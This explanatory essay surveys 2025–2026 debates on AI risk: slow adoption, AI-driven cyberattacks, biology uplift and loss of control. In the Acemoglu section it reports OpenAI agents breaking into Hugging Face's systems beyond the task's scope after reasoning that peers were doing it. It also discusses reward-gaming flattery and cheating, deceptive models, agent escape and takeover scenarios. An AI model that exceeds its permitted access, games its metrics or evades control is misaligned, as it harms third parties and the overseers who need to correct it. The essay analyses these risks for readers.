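The argument works best for clumsy systems, which fail early tests, but a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a manageable engineering problem, partly because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it.

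### The harms that slow adoption would not prevent

A company that uses AI to monitor its staff and hold down their wages has not lost control of anything. The system is doing what its owner wants, so an audit for malfunctions would find nothing wrong. Most of the harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor are like this, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests:

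- massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and greater inequality
- concentration of power, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule
- mass surveillance and entrenched discrimination
- loss of social trust, polluted information and a weaker free press.

People who expect AI to be adopted slowly cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, but not the loss of control over machines that people now fear with AI.

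Narayanan and Kapoor consider economic and social harms "far more important than the catastrophic ones" if they are right that AI is a normal technology. Because this claim is conditional, it can be true even if catastrophe is the greater danger overall. If there is a 10% chance that AI is something far more dangerous, most of the expected loss could still come from that 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they haven't put probabilities on the alternatives. They reject expected-loss calculations for AI because they think the probabilities have no sound basis, and they class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero.

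Slow adoption would also reduce some economic harms, since job losses cause less unemployment when they are spread over many years. So the argument is more convincing for surveillance, inequality and concentrated power, which can build up slowly, than for mass unemployment.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied only the most cautious institutions, and that the boldest users set the pace. Shortly before the reply was written, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

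They also argue that workers do not wait for their institutions to adopt AI. A hospital may spend months choosing and installing a tool to predict sepsis, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing. One of the writers, a doctor, says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The writers attribute this to AI being so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can fit it into their work as they would a new assistant.

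These figures have the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, because they count users but don't measure how much those users rely on AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment. But no hospital committee tested the chatbot first, and such testing is supposed to help keep adoption slow and safe.

The AI Futures Project mainly argues that AI companies, governments and militaries matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they use AI to build better AI, which builds better AI in turn, the result is recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the group expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce superintelligence. The superintelligence could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted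 a gradual increase in automated research with no single moment of breakthrough. The group agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be fast enough to be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay, so they don't address the point about militaries. A reader who thinks militaries are the most likely to give AI dangerous powers can accept everything in the essay and still consider catastrophe the main danger.

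Both sides may be right about adoption, because its average level is a good guide to economic disruption but a poor guide to catastrophe. Suppose that one company in a hundred gives AI agents unrestricted access to its computer systems. Job losses would be roughly a hundredth of what they would be if every company did so, but one company may be enough for an agent to escape and copy itself across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a failure by an obscure user of AI might lead to disaster, but they treat this as a question about misalignment. Their case against catastrophe therefore depends more on whether people can control AI than on how slowly it spreads.

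### Adoption and AI research in 2026

Software engineering is a good test of the normal technology view because AI is very good at it and few rules restrict its use. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and he says it is unclear whether their users are better off. This is what he would expect, and it is consistent with the employment figures, which show little change in total employment in occupations exposed to AI.

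AI companies' own research is a harder case for Narayanan, because the AI Futures Project expects obstacles to matter least there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company also says that its model Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work had reached the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task.

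More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The best outside estimate comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty", according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the earlier pace was 1, the simplest reading of these numbers is:

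Increase in pace: 2 − 1 = 1

Increase due to AI: 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

Pace without help from AI: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

On that reading, AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's present rate of progress. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic therefore stood to benefit if investors believed its research was speeding up, though METR's doubts about the evidence suggest that METR was not simply repeating the company's sales pitch.

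The estimate partly supports each side. Eight times as much code has come with perhaps twice the progress, which suggests that something other than writing code limits research. The comparison is rough because the two figures have different baselines. Narayanan thinks that more work by individual researchers can even slow a field down, since people who use the same AI models may end up with similar ideas. But a doubling in one year is much faster than factories' adaptation to electricity, which took decades. The AI Futures Project was right that AI companies would use their own models quickly and to real effect.

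A doubling does not show that a runaway loop has begun, since that would require each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, and humans still direct most of the work. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

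### "The missing quadrant" and rapid progress

The normal technology view changed as this evidence came in. In April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* discussed the pace of AI research almost as an aside, calling it "not directly relevant to the question of impacts" on the view that risks came mainly from the use of AI. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) had made an explicit exception, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took the possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

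In his September post, he went further and said he expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the hard-to-define work in between. He argues that this human bottleneck is welcome because it gives people chances to oversee AI. Fully automated AI research could remove those chances, so he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. He still doubts that such research would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

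That concession is substantial because if people could lose control of AI while it is still inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere would not protect them. Narayanan and the AI Futures Project now agree on which development to watch, though they disagree about how likely it is and what would follow.

In November Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of their fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously and defend existing professions and rules against change. The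 paper argues that too few people take both seriously.

They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society, and they want institutions to reform. But the first item on their research agenda is now how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

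Their main reason to doubt that it is close is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This evidence could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Narayanan himself gives it little weight in his September post, because AI might soon overcome these limits.

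Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they ask whether testing could become faster. This new position creates a difficulty for the original argument, because slow testing is one of the safeguards that were supposed to keep AI under control in consequential work. If institutions adopt AI more quickly, people will get the benefits sooner but have less time to notice problems.

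### Acemoglu on distorted intelligence

Acemoglu's concern about who benefits from AI does not depend on slow adoption, and it starts with how companies train their models. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He suspects the problem is "distorted intelligence". Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on measures such as user approval or the number of tasks it completes. These measures are imperfect, so a model can raise its score by flattering people or cheating. He also suspects that retraining a whole model for each new skill distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

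His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. In their reasoning log, the agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The incident is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor too, because they expected agents that misbehave this way to fail earlier, less consequential tests.

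When people say AI is misaligned with human objectives, Acemoglu asks which humans they mean. The leaders of AI companies have become enormously richer and more influential, and their interests differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries. A model could do exactly what its developer wanted and still leave most people worse off. But Acemoglu calls preventing a rogue superintelligence the "more urgent challenge" and says the two problems need different responses.

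He also doubts that present AI will produce growth rapid enough to make up for the disruption. In June he told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. If he is right, workers could lose bargaining power long before the economy is rich enough to compensate them easily.

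The economist Joshua Gans answered him on Twitter. Gans accepts the point about interests. Someone always chooses what a model should aim for, and the people who rate its answers during training impose their own judgment on it, sometimes without anyone noticing the bias. But he says the Hugging Face attack illustrates a different problem, in which a system pursues a badly specified goal. AI safety researchers have worried about this for years, and they fear a system that is both superintelligent and distorted.

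This objection is strong because a distorted model will not necessarily stay weak. Acemoglu answers that such a model is "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. He may be right, but narrow training has not yet stopped models from improving, and he does not doubt that current models have impressive capabilities.

Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about remedies. Acemoglu would use simpler measures that are harder to game and confine models to defined areas, such as legal work. Gans objects that such limits would have kept today's AI from the public and would leave experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with harms as they appear. He is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions. His approach works mainly for mistakes that people can survive and correct.

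Acemoglu argues that if AI will transform jobs, politics and daily life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Those who would leave the decision to experts say that voters are too polarised, that the subject is too complex, and that competition will restrain the companies. Acemoglu replies that polarisation can be overcome and that big challenges sometimes bring societies together.

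## Could people use AI to cause mass harm?

A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal trying to hack the hospital's network can start using one today. He doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator, and if a model gives him bad advice, he can usually try again. The obstacles that slow AI's effect on employment therefore offer little protection against misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", although much of their argument elsewhere relies on slow adoption. They wrote this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. By their account, he thinks AI stands out even among general-purpose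 technologies because it gains abilities that its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

### The balance between attack and defence

The attack-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. For example, a tool that finds flaws in software can help the company that wrote the software repair them, but it can also help criminals break in. The tool makes customers safer if the company searches first and they install the repairs promptly, but less safe if repairs take months and criminals need only hours to exploit a flaw.

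A rough formula shows why better defences may not be enough:

Total harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. AI then makes attacks so cheap that criminals try ten times as often, while better defences halve their success rate.

Before: 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million

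After: 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million

The share of attacks that get past defenders has halved, yet losses have risen fivefold. Attackers have the advantage when they can easily repeat attacks, when flaws are fixed slowly, and when software is so common that one flaw opens thousands of networks. Defenders benefit from getting a capable model before attackers do, from updates that install automatically, and from being able to spot an intruder and restore what was lost quickly.

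### How good are the models at hacking?

Researchers test hacking skills on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, compromised the institute's hardest range yet in every run they completed. The company's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

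In earlier tests the institute had planted a weakness for the models to find, but this time it planted none. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. In April, it was still news that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. This gives Thompson some support, though people had expected AI to become good at hacking eventually, and the surprise was how soon it did.

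The perfect score is still limited evidence of how the models would do against real companies. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test could not measure whether the models would have escaped notice. The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The missing security team is probably a more serious limit than the others, especially the extra access, since real intruders often get a foothold by tricking an employee. But Thesis9 reports that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that passes every time may be able to pass harder tests too.

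The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The company puts GPT-6.2 Astra in that category. It released the model with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users.

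### Attacks and software flaws in 2026

For most of the year, better models did not bring a visible wave of attacks. As late as 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

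Some attackers run software that lets an AI agent search a network for weaknesses and learn from each failure. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they combine this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The agents work faster than people and cost little to run, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents also leave enough traces for organisations to find them if they look, though later versions may be stealthier.

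These findings are compatible with the Zero Energy result. Criminals have little need for original research while so many organisations leave familiar weaknesses open.

The number of known flaws has also grown quickly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A second count gives 97,664 for 2026 so far and 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the recent discoveries to people searching with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which sounds reassuring until one applies it to both totals:

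2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

2026 to mid-November: 97,664 × 0.014 ≈ 1,370 exploited flaws

If the number of recorded software flaws doubles and attackers use the same share of them, they use twice as many. This does not necessarily double the danger, because most of these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and reporting a flaw gives the software's maker a chance to fix it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

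However, announcing a flaw also alerts attackers, so defenders have to race to fix it. Figures from the security company Rapid7 show that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a case from November involving OpenEMR, a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Attackers began exploiting five newly listed flaws within 24 hours, and decoy copies of the system set up by VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. These came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers can threaten a very large number of clinics. Such attacks are possible without AI, but AI makes it cheaper to attack many targets at once.

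### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw optimism from the history of computer security. For years, programmers have had automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models, which build on those tools, should call for more drastic measures. They admit that earlier transitions hurt people. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

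The comparison is imperfect because the older tools only report a fault. A skilled person usually still has to turn it into a working attack and find a way through the rest of the network. The Astra models did all of this themselves. If a lack of skill was part of what held attackers back, AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders in a way that better fault-finding alone did not.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives another reason to think that AI helps attackers more for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument that attacks suit automated tools because they clearly either work or fail, while defenders have no equally clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. A person therefore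 has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption weakens their argument here. The caution that keeps untested AI out of a hospital's operations also keeps out AI that would defend the hospital, while an attacker can use whatever he likes. Slow adoption may protect people from an employer's hasty decisions, but it leaves them more exposed to attackers.

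Large software companies are in a better position. Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand repairs in one month this autumn. But a repair doesn't protect a school or a small hospital until someone installs it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of these organisations' systems and rewards for experts who report flaws, and they acknowledge that none of this will happen automatically.

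How long defenders have to prepare depends on how soon strong hacking ability becomes freely available. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, leading open-weight models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, open-weight models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, would be available between about March and June 2027. That would leave little time to repair the computers of every clinic and town council. The institute cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

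### Biological weapons

In biology, people worry that a chatbot could coach someone without training through laboratory work that now takes an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

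Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

Other results suggest AI may have helped modestly. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this calculation before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

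The participants' experience suggests what held them back. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn much of the work by watching. The models also often made technical mistakes, and their users grew less convinced over time that the models were helping.

This is good evidence that AI did not turn novices into virologists in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the models are now more than a year old and newer ones are likely to make fewer technical mistakes. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked and so might get further with good advice.

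Anthropic has judged newer models against two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with novel kinds. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Treating a model as having reached a threshold is a decision about how cautious to be, and it does not show that the model has helped anyone make a weapon. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative.

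Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that information is only one part of a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Society can make each of these harder to acquire, for example by screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking who can get dangerous substances. Such measures work whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a textbook or a university course. They reduce the danger, but they would not stop someone who already had legitimate access to a laboratory.

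### What separates a costly attack from mass death?

Victims of most cyberattacks lose money, data and time. To kill very large numbers of people, an attacker would have to disable essentials such as power, water and hospitals in many places at once, and prevent repairs for longer than people could cope. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could certainly kill people, but a catastrophe would require several further failures at the same time.

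Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that there had been a lot of hype in the past about ever greater catastrophe. That history is a reason to be skeptical of new warnings. But the most damaging attacks used to require rare skills, often found in government agencies that had reasons for restraint. Martin's greatest worry is that powerful tools are becoming available to new people.

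A contagious disease is more likely than a cyberattack to cause mass death because it can spread without further effort from the attacker, and because no one can repair a human body the way a company repairs software. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, in under a year, but well over a million people had died by then. Average losses are a fair measure of how well a bank is handling fraud, since it can survive a thousand small frauds, but in biology one release of a dangerous enough virus could outweigh the defenders' success in stopping every other attack. The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest in computer security and weakest in biology, even though mass death is easier to imagine from a biological attack.

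Very few people want to cause mass death in the first place. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally, and a criminal who wants a ransom needs his victim alive and able to pay. The difficulty is that a weapon of mass destruction takes only a few exceptions. Imagine that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. The expected number of people with both the desire and the ability then depends on how many have the ability:

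10,000 capable people: 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001

10 million capable people: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want such a thing. But it shows how AI could greatly increase the danger without making anyone more malicious or giving the best experts any new ability. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI had yet made that many more people capable. People in their trial were held back by a lack of manual skill and reliable technical advice, and AI developers are working to improve that advice for good medical reasons.

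## Could AI systems escape human control?

AI could do harm even if nobody used it maliciously, because a system could pursue an aim that its developers never meant to give it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fear of such a loss of control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on 8 September 2026, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

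The two posts are good evidence of what some people inside these companies believe, but not of whether they are right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) likewise thinks Coxon is well placed to report how his colleagues think, but sees less reason to trust AI researchers on how the world works outside their field. Coxon had not explained how extinction would happen, so judging his warning means examining the argument others have made for it.

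### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a catastrophic loss of control rests on four premises:

1. AI will outperform people at most work.
2. Training does not reliably give AI systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. These systems will hold, or manage to gain, enough power to act on their goals.
4. People could not correct the resulting harm.

Superior ability would make a misaligned system dangerous rather than merely defective. The agent that went round in circles in its racing game had the wrong goal, but its developers could easily see the problem. If training reliably produced the intended goals, a system could be brilliant and powerful and still do what its owner wanted. That might be terrible for everyone else, but some people would still be in control.

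An AI system's danger depends partly on its power to act. A chess program can beat every human player but endangers nobody, because it can only move pieces. If people could recover from an AI system's failure, it would be an accident. It might kill many people, but engineers would then find the fault and fix it, as they do after a plane crash.

The argument fails if any one premise is false, so moderate doubts about each of them add up. Suppose that one person is 80% confident of each premise, assuming that the ones before it are true, and another person is only 50% confident:

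0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

The numbers are invented, but the four premises do make one another more likely. A system that outperforms people at most work is also more likely to find a way to gain power and to foresee how people would try to stop it. Treating the premises as independent therefore underestimates the probability that all four are true.

### Will AI outperform people at most work?

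The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "superintelligence" describes anything real. In September 2026 he wrote an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

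Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be smarter still. He adds that Pinker has doubted this kind of progress since 2019. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow equations. Alexander also argues that mental abilities tend to rise together in humans, rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

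The comparison between AI models is weaker than it looks, because developers trained each generation with more computing power than the last, so its skills would have improved together even if they were unrelated. But the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. In a commentary on the piece, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AI could improve itself without first being better than people at everything.

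Pinker's point about experiments still holds despite this reply. A superintelligence could not deduce a new drug or weapon by thought alone. It would need laboratory trials, which take time and which people might notice. This limits how fast a system could gain new knowledge, though not how much it could eventually learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always used tools to increase theirs. By that standard, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors, and people who use AI can keep up with AI. The AI Futures Project answers with a parody paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has no single measure, so it is unclear whether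 a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is.

The parody refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but not the claim that people with good tools could keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few real jobs to resemble chess, because most don't depend on fast calculation. How long it takes to learn a job is also in dispute. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice, but the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. This suggests that the cars progressed slowly because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, which developers may be able to improve.

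The job that matters most to this dispute is AI research, since a system that is good at it could help build its successor. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that growth was steady, the nine months to September 2026, when Anthropic published the model's system card, contained three doublings:

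Growth in nine months: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Efficiency in December 2025: 2.3 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.29

AI would then have gone within a year from less than a third of the best experts' efficiency to more than double it.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and efficient use of computers is only one part of research. The researchers also gave the model its problems, so the study did not test whether it could find a problem worth solving.

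AI is doing a great deal of work inside the companies that build it. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. That figure measures the amount of work, not its value, so it can't show that AI does three quarters of OpenAI's useful research. Pachocki strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed until AI largely drives its own development, but he bases this on internal results, which outsiders can't check. Still, the premise about ability has better support than it did a year ago. Even Marcus, who rejects the prediction of extinction, presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent.

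### Does training produce the intended goals?

Pinker has long argued that the fear of AI confuses intelligence with motive. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he described intelligence as the ability to find means to an end. Intelligence does not supply the end, he argued, so a machine would not start wanting to rule the world just because it had become very intelligent. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, recalls that book's skepticism and begins with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence that appears to be safely aligned brings people cures for most diseases and an end to poverty before killing them.

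Most people who fear loss of control agree with Pinker that intelligence does not supply goals, and they conclude that greater intelligence won't by itself make a machine kind. Their argument doesn't require a machine that wants to dominate anyone. In the ending that Pinker quotes, the AI is covering the land with factories and solar panels, and it kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment". Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any large project, so a system could seek them whatever its final goal was. Pinker's argument works well against the film robot that rebels because it resents its makers, but less well against a system that pursues its goal with indifference to people.

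Even so, a system will not necessarily seek something just because it would be useful. It might have modest goals, or aim to stay within its instructions as well as finish its task. Whether it does depends on training, which Pachocki considers far from reliable. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, adjusting the system each time so that it scores a little better. They do not write its goals into it, and the largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise them.

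*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple example of what can go wrong. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training this looked the same as pursuing the coin and earned the same score, so the difference could appear only when someone moved the coin.

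Pachocki sees the same difficulty at a much larger scale. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long term. As models become more capable, they meet situations less and less like their training, and the values they learned may not carry over.

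Developers have two main ways to make models behave better, and he finds weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour during training, but this depends on covering the right situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers they had no permission to access. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good behaviour, but if they then train it hard to achieve difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

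Some pessimists go further. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes their worry that training produces a mix of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high scores, and that these drives will lead to disaster once systems become more powerful. The worry is reasonable, but strangeness alone does not make a motive dangerous. Today's models probably have inhuman drives already, and they often behave acceptably in situations they weren't trained for. Whatever produces that good behaviour might keep working in stronger models, but nobody has a theory that predicts for how long.

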